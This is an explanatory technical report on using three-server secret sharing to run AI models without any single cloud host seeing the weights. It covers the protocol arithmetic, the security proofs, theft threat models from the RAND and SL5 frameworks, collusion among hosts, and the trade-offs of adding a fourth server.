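# Three-server secure inference as a way to hide model weights from cloud operators

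## Secret sharing and the three-server setup

Three-server secure inference runs a trained AI model on other organisations' machines without letting any one organisation read the model. The model owner splits every weight (a number the model has learned) into random-looking shares and distributes the shares among three servers with separate operators. The servers then use the shares to perform inference, which means turning an input into an output. The technique belongs to secure multiparty computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data.

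### Why ordinary hosting exposes weights

A company that rents machines from a host, such as a cloud provider, can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network. *Confidential Computing Primer*, documentation from the AI company Cohere, contrasts these protections with data in use, which traditionally has none. While a program runs, its data is unencrypted in memory. The host's operating system can read it, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine.

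The weights are exposed because a model produces its answer through a very long series of additions and multiplications by its weights, and an ordinary processor needs the actual value of a weight to multiply by it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore states that inference requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. The guide describes homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them, as too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

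The weights are also exposed for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a serving system copies them into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) at startup and leaves them there unchanged, perhaps for millions of requests. Anyone who can read and interpret that memory once has the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's guidance for protected deployments, lists a host administrator reading a customer's memory among the threats to guard against. NVIDIA uses hardware that isolates the readable weights, whereas secret sharing ensures that no host ever has a readable weight.

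### Splitting a number into three shares

All arithmetic is modulo 2^k, so every value is a whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1, and results that overflow wrap around to 0. Real systems often use k = 64 because processors already handle 64-bit numbers. Weights are usually fractions, so the software first scales them and rounds them to whole numbers.

To share a secret number v, the model owner draws two numbers v1 and v2 at random from the whole range and sets v3 = v − v1 − v2 (mod 2^k). The three shares then add up to v. In replicated secret sharing each server receives two of them:

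- server A holds v1 and v2,
- server B holds v2 and v3,
- server C holds v3 and v1.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to run language models on three servers. Other papers distribute the shares in mirror image, which makes no substantive difference.

Suppose k = 8, so all arithmetic is modulo 256, and the weight is 7. The owner draws 100 and 200 at random, so the last share has to be 219, because 100 + 200 + 219 = 519 and 519 − 2 × 256 = 7. Server A holds 100 and 200, which sum to 44 modulo 256. If the missing share were 212, the weight would be 0; if it were 213, the weight would be 1. Each of the 256 possible weights matches exactly one value of the missing share, and the owner's random draw makes each of those values equally likely. A's shares therefore carry no information about the weight, however much computing power A has.

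Because the shares are added modulo 256, a share can be larger than the secret. If they were ordinary non-negative numbers added without wrapping, a server that held a share of 5 would know that the secret was at least 5.

Any two servers, however, hold all three shares between them. If the operators of A and B combine their shares, they can add 100, 200 and 219 to recover the weight. The secrecy of the whole model depends on no two operators doing this.

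### Adding and multiplying on shares

The servers can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages, because each server adds the shares it holds, position by position. Suppose the input to the model is 3, with shares 50, 90 and 119 (they sum to 259, which is 3 modulo 256). The sum of weight and input then has shares 150, 34 and 82, which add up to 266, or 10 modulo 256. Server A can compute the 150 and the 34 by itself, and B and C can compute their own pairs. Multiplying by a number that everyone knows also needs no messages, because each server multiplies its own shares by that number.

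Multiplying one secret by another is harder. The product of weight and input is

(100 + 200 + 219) × (50 + 90 + 119),

and this expands into nine cross-products. If each server held just one share of each number, nobody could compute 100 × 90, because one server would have the 100 and another the 90. Holding two shares solves the problem: for every one of the nine there is a server with both factors. The protocol assigns each cross-product to exactly one server.

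| | input share 50 | input share 90 | input share 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **weight share 100** | A: 5,000 | A: 9,000 | C: 11,900 |
| **weight share 200** | A: 10,000 | B: 18,000 | B: 23,800 |
| **weight share 219** | C: 10,950 | B: 19,710 | C: 26,061 |

Each server adds its three products and reduces the sum modulo 256 before any server has sent anything. Server A gets 24,000, which reduces to 192. B gets 61,510, which reduces to 70, and C gets 48,911, which reduces to 15. The three results add up to 277, which is 21 modulo 256, the product of 7 and 3.

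Each server now has only one share of the product, but it needs two for the next multiplication. Each server must therefore send its local result to one neighbour, and sending it unchanged would leak information.

Suppose A sent its plain 192 to C. C already holds the weight share 100 and the input share 50, so it could subtract their product and learn that 50 times the missing weight share plus 100 times the missing input share equals 56, modulo 256. If C's operator had also sent the prompt, as any customer can, it would know that the input was 3 and that the missing input share was therefore 90. Only two values of the missing weight share, 72 and 200, would then satisfy the equation, so the weight would be either 135 or 7. A single message would have cut the candidates from 256 to two, and a few more queries would identify the weight.

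To prevent this, the servers first add a sharing of zero: three random-looking numbers, one for each server, that cancel out. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Fully Secure Three-Party Computation via Sublinear Distributed Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain how to make one almost for free. During setup each pair of servers agrees on a secret key. For every multiplication, both members of a pair feed their key and a public counter into a pseudorandom function, a keyed procedure whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and so they arrive at the same number. Say that A and B get 40, B and C get 220, and C and A get 7. Each server takes the difference of its two numbers as its mask:

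- A uses 40 − 7 = 33,
- B uses 220 − 40 = 180,
- C uses 7 − 220, which is 43 modulo 256.

The masks add up to 256, which is zero modulo 256, so the masked results, 225, 250 and 58, still sum to 21. A sends 225 to C, B sends 250 to A, and C sends 58 to B. Each server now holds two shares of the product in the same pattern as before, so the servers can begin the next step. C cannot remove the mask from 225, because the 40 in it came from a key that only A and B hold.

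The counter advances each time because a mask is safe to use only once. If A used the same mask twice, C could subtract one message from the other to cancel the mask. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system for language models, rules out reusing masks for the same reason.

A multiplication thus requires each server to send one number and takes one round, an exchange that all servers must finish before they go on. Most of a neural network's work consists of long sums of products, and a server can add up all its local results for such a sum before it masks and sends anything. A sum of 4,096 products therefore requires each server to send only one number, the same as a single product. As *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) notes, communication depends only on the size of the output. The remaining steps, such as comparisons and exponentials, do not reduce as neatly to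 sums of products and need longer exchanges.

### Who takes part, and what the servers may do

Dong and colleagues separate three roles: a model owner who has the weights, a client (a user or a program) with a prompt, and three servers that do the computing. They suggest placing the servers with different cloud vendors, for instance Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The owner splits the model into shares once and sends them to the servers, which can reuse them for any number of requests. For each request, the client splits its prompt in the same way and sends each server its part. The servers run the model on the shares of the model and the prompt, then return shares of the output, which the client adds up to get the answer. No server sees the prompt or the answer.

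One organisation can play more than one role. A cloud vendor could own the model and also run one of the servers, although it would then already know the weights. For a company that wants to hide its weights from the hosts it rents from, the relevant case is running none of the three servers itself.

The scheme assumes an honest majority, which for three servers means that at most one is corrupt. A server may be corrupt because its operator is dishonest or because an outside attacker has taken control of it. The example with A and B shows why the limit is one. More generally, Araki, Barak and colleagues note in *Optimized Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious Adversaries* (2017) that without an honest majority, no general method of joint computation can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Two-party protocols exist, but they must use public-key cryptography, and Boyle and colleagues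 cite the extra computation and traffic this requires as a main reason for preferring three parties.

Cryptographers also distinguish corrupt servers by their behaviour. A semi-honest server follows the protocol exactly, but its operator may study all the data it handles. The operator could copy the server's entire memory every second for a team of analysts, and the server would still be semi-honest as long as it kept sending the right numbers. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for example by sending a wrong number in place of the 225. PUMA's guarantees cover at most one semi-honest server and no malicious ones, while stronger protocols cover one malicious server.

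### What the security proof means

A server's shares of a single weight reveal nothing about it, but the server handles billions of shares and receives a steady stream of messages, which together might leak something. The security proof uses a simulator to address this possibility.

A server's view is everything it sees during a run: the shares it received, its keys and all incoming messages. The proof describes a program, the simulator, that uses random numbers to imitate this view without access to the secrets. If nobody can tell the imitation from the real view, then the server's operator cannot have learned anything useful about the secrets from taking part.

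Dong and colleagues write the condition in its standard form. For every corrupted server i and every input x, there must be an efficient simulator S such that

{view_i(x), output(x)} ≈ {S(i, x_i, F_i(x)), F(x)}.

F is the function the servers are meant to compute, x_i is server i's input, and F_i(x) is server i's part of the result. In this setting, x_i and F_i(x) are only shares. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart.

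The simulator for the multiplication above is simple. It imitates C's view by drawing random numbers for C's shares of the weight and the input, and another random number in place of each message from A. C received 225 in the real run and might receive 14 in the simulation. Because the mask in the real message is random from C's standpoint, 225 was no more likely than 14, and C can learn nothing about the weight from either number. Boyle and colleagues prove their protocol secure in this way. They find that, until the outputs appear, the simulation differs from the real run only in how the incoming message is produced, and the mask hides that difference.

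With truly random masks, the two views follow exactly the same distribution, and the guarantee holds however much computing power an attacker has. With masks from a pseudorandom function, it holds as long as nobody can tell the function's outputs from random numbers. In practice the function is a standard cipher. *FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020), a three-server system for neural networks, uses AES, which already protects much of the world's stored data. Every layer of the model starts from shares and ends in shares, so adding layers does not weaken the guarantee.

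The proof covers only a single server acting alone, not two that pool their shares. Dong and colleagues add that PUMA does not hide the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers, and that it does not defend against someone who studies the answers. A client who learns about the model from correct outputs has not broken the protocol, because the protocol is meant to deliver those outputs.

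### From single bits to language models

Boyle and colleagues trace the sharing scheme to a 1989 paper by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, and its efficient multiplication to a protocol that Toshinori Araki and four co-authors presented in 2016. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki wanted to let an owner specify exactly which groups of people could recover a secret. The 2016 protocol worked on circuits of single bits, and each server sent one bit for every AND gate, the one-bit version of a multiplication. *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (Furukawa, Lindell and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of this line of work, reports more than seven billion such gates per second, and more than one billion for a variant that withstands a malicious server. In a later patent, *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Three-Server Model* (2022), Payman Mohassel and Peter Rindal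 recall that work on secure machine learning had mostly used two servers and so missed these gains. Their system, *ABY3* (2018), used three. It also let servers convert between shares of whole numbers, which suit multiplication, and shares of single bits, which suit comparisons.

Later systems ran larger models. FALCON ran image-recognition networks with up to 138 million parameters and could detect a malicious server. *CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) moved the whole computation onto GPUs and handled a network of more than 150 layers, when most secure protocols still dealt with a few tens of layers and a few hundred thousand parameters. Work then moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. PUMA can load an existing transformer without retraining it. Dong and colleagues used it to run LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, and generating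 one token (a word or part of a word) took a little under five minutes. LLaMA-7B is about fifty times the size of FALCON's largest network but far smaller than the largest models of 2025, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic put at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

Almost all of this work was motivated by concern about private data rather than stolen weights. *ABY3* is designed for data owners who want to train a model on their combined records. *FALCON*'s main example is detecting child abuse images, where the law forbids anyone to collect the originals in one place. *PUMA* opens with users who must hand chat logs or bank transactions to a service provider, although its protocol also protects the weights. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise.

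A model owner cares first about hiding the weights and treats the client's privacy as a welcome extra. A fast result from a system with public weights is therefore not evidence of how fast inference would be with hidden weights. "Three-party" can also describe different arrangements. In the quantized BERT system, the parties are the model owner, the data owner and an assistant, so the model owner has to run one of the machines. In several of the systems that Dong and colleagues compare, two servers compute while the third party only supplies them with random numbers. CryptGPU and PUMA are closer to the rented-machine case, because both can keep the weights in replicated shares on three servers, none of which needs to belong to the model owner.

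## Who could take the weights, and which attackers this stops

### Where models run

Companies mostly sell large models as cloud services, often from machines that belong to someone else. Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe four forms of deployment in *From Models to Services* (2026). In a public API deployment, the provider controls the model and outsiders reach only the API, the interface through which customers' programs send prompts and get answers. In a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. In a reseller deployment, intermediaries relay requests between customers and a provider. In a decentralised deployment, different parts of the model run on machines with different owners.

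A public API may run on a host that the customer never deals with. In 2025, for instance, Amazon's Bedrock service offered Anthropic's Claude models from accounts that Amazon ran and model providers could not enter. This kept customers' prompts from Anthropic, but it also left Amazon holding a working copy of the weights. Weights can also be hosted abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A foreign government, as well as the companies involved, could get access to weights at such a site.

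Zhou and colleagues sort attackers on AI services into six classes, from users who only send queries to suppliers of tampered software. None of the six includes a host that steals the provider's weights. The closest class is a provider or middleman who reads customers' data or secretly substitutes another model. Model owners have to turn to the security frameworks written for AI companies for an account of weight theft.

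### RAND's five security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level (SL) describes what it would probably take to stop one class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main conditions for weights on rented machines |
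|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud account is acceptable |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, encrypted in storage, with a log of every access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No other organisation uses the same machines, and the cloud network is reserved for sensitive data |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | At least a separate room, and confidential computing when available |
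| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that nobody has yet built |

Up to SL3, RAND treats the cloud company as a supplier. The model owner has to check that any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material is as secure as the owner itself. This check covers people and procedures, but the supplier's administrators can still read its servers' memory.

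RAND adds a technical barrier against them only at SL4, where it calls for confidential computing. This runs the model in a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE must generate the encryption key for the weights and keep it inside, run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response, and withstand physical attack. The GPU versions available in 2024 could not withstand physical attack. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, though a specially arranged one might.

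RAND's experts disagreed about much at the upper security levels, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. For SL5, RAND recommends a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that guards cryptographic keys. This version would hold the weights, and its hardware would allow inference and limited further training but never output them. RAND knew of no existing implementation.

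### The SL5 standard of 2026

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and data-centre operators, issued a first draft of a standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

Their draft prohibits every connection to an outside network. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, including one that performs inference, must sit in a "Weight Enclave" within a single facility. Enclaves in different facilities may not have a direct network link. The draft is intended mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, so it has no public-facing parts. In a talk a year earlier (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart had listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at SL5 at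 all.

Thiergart and colleagues also require AI chips that can block the host server from accessing their memory, prove which software they are running, and resist tampering. They judge that current chips don't fully meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a TEE in the server's main processor.

Neither RAND's security levels nor the SL5 draft includes MPC. Both have rules with similar names, such as multiparty authorisation, but these require several people to approve a sensitive command and do not involve computing on shares. RAND says it avoided SL5 measures that need novel research, which may explain why it left out MPC in 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing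 came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, but MPC was not in the top ten.

MPC is also hard to combine with a defence that both frameworks include, a hardware cap on how much data can leave the protected machines. RAND suggests that at SL4 the total output per year should stay below, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. In three-server inference, each server has to send one number, typically of eight bytes, for every output of a matrix multiplication. To process one token through one matrix with 4,096 outputs, each server therefore has to send about 33,000 bytes, which would use up 20 seconds of the allowance, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices.

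The three servers could not work under that output cap. The cap matters less for a single server, because the shares on it are useless alone. But without it, the model owner loses a safeguard that would slow down a thief who had broken into two servers. It is unclear how much the safeguard would help, since some of RAND's experts thought output caps extremely useful and others thought them ineffective.

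Most companies are far from SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5. Secret sharing across three servers removes the need to trust one cloud company's staff and defences, which is often the realistic alternative for a company at SL2 or SL3.

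### The attackers one by one

| Attacker | Does three-server inference stop the theft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Curious administrator at one host | Yes | The server's memory, disks and incoming messages contain only shares and masked numbers |
| Intruder who controls one host | Yes, if the protocol withstands a malicious server | Reading everything reveals no weights, but a semi-honest protocol gives no guarantee once the intruder alters messages |
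| Person with physical access to one host's machines | Yes, on the same condition | Even the processor works only on shares |
| Government that compels one host | Yes, as long as its power stops at that host | The host has no whole weights to hand over |
| Intruder in two hosts | No | Two servers hold all three shares of every weight |
| Thief inside the model owner | No | The owner keeps whole copies |
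| Paying user | No | The user receives correct answers and can learn from them |

The administrator is the easiest attacker to stop, because copied shares stay useless however long someone keeps them, but a thief can keep an encrypted disk until someone finds the key or breaks the cipher.

An intruder who controls server C can alter its messages as well as read them. If the intruder also has an ordinary customer account, they could add a chosen number to one of C's messages in the middle of the model. The later layers would then work on the altered value, and the intruder would see the effect in the answer. By repeating this, the intruder could probe the model's inner layers, which ordinary customers cannot do. A protocol with security against malicious servers detects the altered message and stops before the answer appears. PUMA has no such check, so its guarantee covers the administrator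 but not this intruder. A model owner who worries about hackers should therefore ask for security against malicious servers and be wary of speed figures from systems without it.

Secret sharing has its clearest advantage over current TEEs against attackers with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the unencrypted data inside a conventional chip makes the chip a target, and that vendors of commercial confidential computing do not claim to stop physical attacks. With secret sharing, someone who opens the chip finds the same useless shares as someone who reads the disk. The protection fails if two hosts keep machines in the same building and the attacker can reach both.

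A government can order a host to hand over its disks, install monitoring software or let agents into the building. If the order reaches only one host, the agents get only that server's shares. If two hosts answer to the same government, it can demand both sets of shares. It may also demand the weights directly from the model owner. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use the state's power at home. The shares protect only the secrecy of the weights, so a government that cannot read the model can still order a host under its authority to switch off its server.

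An intruder can breach the two hosts at different times. The weights stay the same while a model is in service, so shares copied from A in January still combine with shares copied from B in June. The model owner can prevent this by periodically re-splitting the weights with fresh random numbers, so that old shares no longer combine with new ones. Re-splitting doesn't stop an intruder who gets into both hosts between the same two refreshes. It also doesn't help if all three servers install the same tampered software update, which gives the attacker control of every server without separate break-ins. The likelihood of a double breach depends mostly on the choice of hosts.

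Three-server inference changes little about the risk from the model owner's own staff. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The SL3 measures against them limit who can reach the weights and what the software lets those people do. For example, RAND suggests that at most 50 people have direct access to the weights, on an isolated network, and that at most 20 be able to copy them. Other authorised staff would work through interfaces designed to make it hard to extract the full weights. Hosting the model in shares can help a little, because the engineers who run the live service no longer need access to whole weights.

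Paying users can still try to recover weights from the model's answers, or train a copy on those answers, when inference runs on three servers. Three-server inference can also make these users harder to catch. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes software that blocks suspicious queries, such as those that look like an attempt to train a copy, but a server that holds only shares cannot read the queries. The model owner can restore these checks by running its own gateway, a computer that receives each prompt, inspects it and then splits it into shares for the three servers. The gateway needs no weights, so it creates no new place to steal them. Clients then have to let the model owner see their prompts, as they already do with an ordinary API.

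### What every host can still see

Shares hide the values of numbers but not how many there are or what the servers do with them. Each host can observe:

- **The architecture.** A server has to know which operation comes next, so its operator can read the full sequence of layers from the program.
- **The size of each layer.** A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights becomes tables of shares with the same dimensions. Adding up the tables gives the number of parameters.
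- **The length of prompts and answers.** The shares of a prompt normally have one row per token, and the servers repeat the computation for each token they generate.
- **Timing and volume.** Hosts see when requests arrive and how many there are. If clients connect directly, hosts also see their network addresses.

Clients can obscure the lengths by padding every prompt to a fixed size, but the servers must then compute on the padding. The running time reveals little about the weights, because servers cannot vary their work according to values they cannot read. RAND lists running times that do not depend on the weights as an SL5 measure against timing attacks, and secret sharing largely provides this as a by-product. The exception is any step where the protocol deliberately reveals a result, such as the signal that an answer is complete.

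For many companies, the exposure that matters most is the architecture, which three host organisations learn instead of one. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. If the weights ever leak, every host will already have the architecture. RAND also considers architecture harder to protect than weights under any form of hosting, because an engineer can remember it and many employees need to know it.

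Design knowledge can be valuable without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The paper treats such knowledge as a separate asset with its own five security levels, and accepts that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Three-server inference suits a company with those priorities, but is much less suitable if the company's main advantage is an unusual architecture, which the hosts can see. The hosts do not see the training data or training methods, because inference does not need them. The paper adds that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and splitting the weights into shares hides that evidence too.

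### Where whole weights remain

Secret sharing protects only the copy of the model that the three servers run. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the main routes to theft and notes that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

The **training cluster** holds the whole weights before anyone splits them. Many companies rent that cluster as well, and if they rent it from one of the three hosts, that host could already have copied the model. The same applies to later fine-tuning on rented machines. An owner who wants to keep the weights from a particular cloud company has to keep all training off that company's machines or protect the training in some other way.

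Attackers could also take **backups and research copies**. Training software regularly saves the weights so that a crash does not destroy months of work, and researchers need copies for experiments. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL3 benchmark restricts weights to a few centrally managed locations and prohibits employees from making further copies. If two hosts back up their shares with the same outside company, that company has all three shares of every weight.

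The third place is the **machine that makes the shares**. It reads the whole model, generates the random numbers and temporarily holds all three shares. For a model with seven billion parameters, two random 64-bit numbers per weight take up 112 gigabytes, so software may generate them from a short secret seed instead. The seed is then almost as sensitive as the model, because in the arrangement described earlier, server B lacks only the first share of each weight, and an intruder in B could compute that share from the seed. The owner should run this machine itself, disconnect it from other networks while it works, and erase the seed and the shares afterwards.

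An attacker could also intercept the shares on their way to the servers. Someone who taps two of the connections can reconstruct the model, though tapping only one reveals nothing, so each connection needs its own encryption key. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. A model owner could sensibly apply the same rule every time it splits the model or sends out new shares.

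## Choosing three or four hosts

Any two hosts' shares are enough to rebuild the model, so the owner needs a set of hosts in which a single attacker is unlikely to compromise two over all the years the model is worth stealing. Signing contracts with three different companies does not guarantee this.

### What independence requires

Two servers are independent, for this purpose, if nothing that lets an attacker compromise one also lets the attacker compromise the other. Hosts can be linked in at least five ways.

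| What two hosts may share | How one attacker reaches both | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A parent company orders both to hand over their shares | Companies with no common controlling owner |
| Administrators | One stolen login opens machines at both | Different staff, accounts and keys at each host |
| Software | One flaw or tampered update works on both | Different operating systems, and separate review of each update |
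| Hardware | One flaw in a chip or its firmware exposes memory at both | Chips from different makers |
| Jurisdiction | One government compels both | Hosts and parent companies under different governments |

Model owners can easily overlook who administers the servers. An owner who rents bare machines from three clouds will probably use the same engineers, deployment tool and login for all of them. A thief who steals that login can collect every share of the weights without attacking any of the clouds. The owner can prevent this by giving each cloud its own team and credentials, or by having each host run its own server.

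Software is the hardest shared dependency to remove. All three servers have to follow the same protocol exactly, which is easiest if they run the same program. A second implementation by different programmers would protect against some flaws, but someone has to write it, audit it and keep it compatible with the first.

### Whether cloud companies would collude

Dong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that big vendors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft will not collude to reconstruct a client's information. Wagh and colleagues similarly assume that government regulation or other social deterrents will keep the servers from colluding. *MORSE*, a 2024 paper on a two-server system, argues that commercial risk deters cloud companies from revealing their shares to each other, because the receiving company would gain evidence of a data leak and could then take legal action and win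 over the other's customers.

This argument works when a company makes an unwelcome offer to a rival, but it is much weaker when both companies want the model. A needs only one more share of each weight, from B or C. Once A has rebuilt the model, it has its own theft to hide and little reason to report anyone. An outsider could also bribe one administrator at each of two companies without either company's involvement, and neither company would then have evidence against the other.

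Collusion also leaves no trace in the computation. The conspirators copy the shares from two servers and add them up on another machine, while the servers keep following the protocol. Checks against malicious servers therefore do not detect the theft. The model owner would have to learn of it some other way, such as from a host's access logs, an informant or the appearance of a copy.

That limits how well penalties can deter collusion. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which also concerns a two-server protocol, points to a game-theoretic scheme by Gong and co-authors meant to make collusion unprofitable. But if a model were worth $100 million to the colluders and they had a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

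It is therefore fairly safe to assume that big vendors won't collude as a matter of company policy, but less safe to assume this of everyone with access to the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have separate owners and staff, but all three are American companies, so the US government has power over all of them. They also develop AI models and could use a competitor's weights.

### The odds of losing two hosts

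Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaching each host during the model's life, and the breaches are independent. The chance of breaching exactly two of three hosts is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance of breaching all three is 0.001, so the total chance of theft is 0.028. With a single host that holds readable weights, the chance of theft is 0.1, so splitting the model makes theft about 3.6 times less likely.

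A common cause, such as a flaw in shared software, could compromise every host at once. If the chance of this is 0.05, the risk of theft with three hosts rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077, and the risk with a single host rises to 0.145. Splitting the model then makes theft only 1.9 times less likely.

About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Halving the chance of a breach at every host would lower the total from 0.077 to 0.057, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 0.052. Extra security at the individual hosts cannot bring the total below 0.05. The inputs are only illustrations, but whenever the common cause is about as likely as a breach of one host, an owner gains more from making the hosts different than from making each of them a little stronger.

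### When one server cheats

These odds assume that breaching one server is harmless, which is true only if that server keeps following the protocol or the others catch it when it doesn't. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) examines a three-server system built for World, a project that scans people's irises so that nobody can register twice. The system used a semi-honest protocol, and the auditors warned that one malicious server is enough to compromise it. An attacker can therefore target the weakest host. With the figures above, the chance that an attacker breaches at least one of three hosts is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, nearly three times the risk at a single host. Not every such breach would reveal the weights, but the security proof no longer rules it out.

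The earlier multiplication of 7 by 3 shows how cheating can reveal a weight. The servers ended with the shares 225, 250 and 58, which add up to 21 modulo 256, and C was supposed to send the 58 to B. Suppose that an intruder controls C and knows that the input was 3 because they also have a customer account. Suppose too that the model's next step depends on whether the product is negative, and that the intruder can tell from the model's answer whether it was. Modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers.

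The intruder makes C add 107 to its share, then keep the result, 165, and send the same value to B. The shares still match, but they now add up to 128 instead of 21, so the model treats the product as negative. If C had added 106, the total would have been 127 and the sign would not have changed. The intruder can find this turning point in at most eight queries by halving the range of possible offsets each time. The product must be 128 − 107 = 21, and the weight must be 7.

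A real model adds up thousands of products at a time, and its answers only faintly reflect the sign of any one inner value, so a real attack would need far more queries. The masks on C's incoming messages do not prevent the attack, because the intruder learns from the answer or from any other value the servers reveal during the computation.

Wagh and colleagues use replicated shares to catch such cheating. Two servers hold each share, so a server that needs a missing share can ask both holders and compare their replies. That comparison alone would not expose the 165, because C gave B the same number that it kept, so the servers also have to verify the products. In the protocol by Boyle and colleagues, each server proves that it multiplied correctly, and the proof is much shorter than the list of multiplications.

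If a check fails, the servers stop, and the intruder never sees the answer to the altered computation. The intruder learns from each attempt only that the servers detected it, which the intruder could have predicted. This works only if the servers run the check before releasing the answer. A server can still halt the model for everyone by cheating on every request or refusing to take part, and Wagh and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

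The checks add computation and traffic. Least Authority suggests instead keeping the semi-honest protocol and running each server inside a TEE, so that an intruder cannot easily change what the server does. The secrecy of the weights then depends partly on the hardware, a dependence that many owners adopt secret sharing to avoid.

### What a fourth server adds

It is natural to expect a fourth server to make theft harder. In the usual four-server protocols it makes theft easier. Koti, Patra and colleagues (2021), in *Tetrad*, split each secret number into four shares and give every server three of them:

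- server 0 holds shares 1, 2 and 3,
- server 1 holds shares 1, 3 and 4,
- server 2 holds shares 2, 3 and 4,
- server 3 holds shares 1, 2 and 4.

With four servers, each lacks a different share, so any two can still rebuild every weight, but an attacker now has six pairs to target instead of three. If each host has an independent 0.1 chance of being breached, the chance that two or more are breached is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.052. Under an honest-majority assumption, four servers can tolerate only one corrupt server, because two would be half, and tolerating two requires at least five servers. With five servers and a suitable sharing, an attacker would have to breach three to get the model, and the chance of that would be about 0.009.

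The fourth server helps against cheating. In the three-server scheme, each share is on two servers. If they report different values, the mismatch shows that one of them cheated, but not which one. In Tetrad, each share is on three servers, and at most one of them is corrupt, so any value that two of them report must be right.

This makes the checks simpler and means they require less communication. To add up a series of products and round the result, Tetrad's servers send five numbers in total, including those sent during preparation. Koti and colleagues count 18 for BLAZE and SWIFT, two three-server protocols that also withstand a malicious server. Tetrad also needs only two of its four servers for most of the work after a request arrives, which lowers the cost of renting them.

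Koti and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection against a cheat:

- **Security with abort.** The honest parties stop, although the cheat may already have received the output.
- **Fairness.** Either everyone receives the output or nobody does.
- **Guaranteed output delivery.** Everyone receives the correct output whatever the cheat does.

Tetrad has versions for the second and third levels. Guaranteed delivery prevents one hostile host from shutting down the service, but an owner should check how a protocol achieves it. Some protocols identify a server that must be honest and give it the unsplit inputs, including the weights, so that it can finish the computation alone.

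Three servers that stop when they detect cheating are the better choice for an owner who mainly fears theft. Four servers are better for an owner who wants a service that no single host can halt and can accept nearly twice the risk of two hosts being breached.

### The model owner as a participant

The owner seems a good candidate to run one of the three servers because it already knows the weights. If it runs C, clouds A and B are the only pair that could still collude to rebuild the model. If the owner's server is secure, the chance of theft through independent breaches falls from 0.028 to 0.01.

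An owner with enough hardware to run one of the servers would not need the clouds, because the same hardware could run the whole unsplit model with capacity to spare. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Large-Scale MPC* that, with replicated shares, each server does two ordinary sums of products for every one in the original computation.

The owner can instead act as a dealer, the party that only supplies random numbers in some of the two-server systems mentioned earlier. In those systems, each server holds just one share of every number, and the servers multiply using a "Beaver triple", which is two random numbers and their product, all split into shares.

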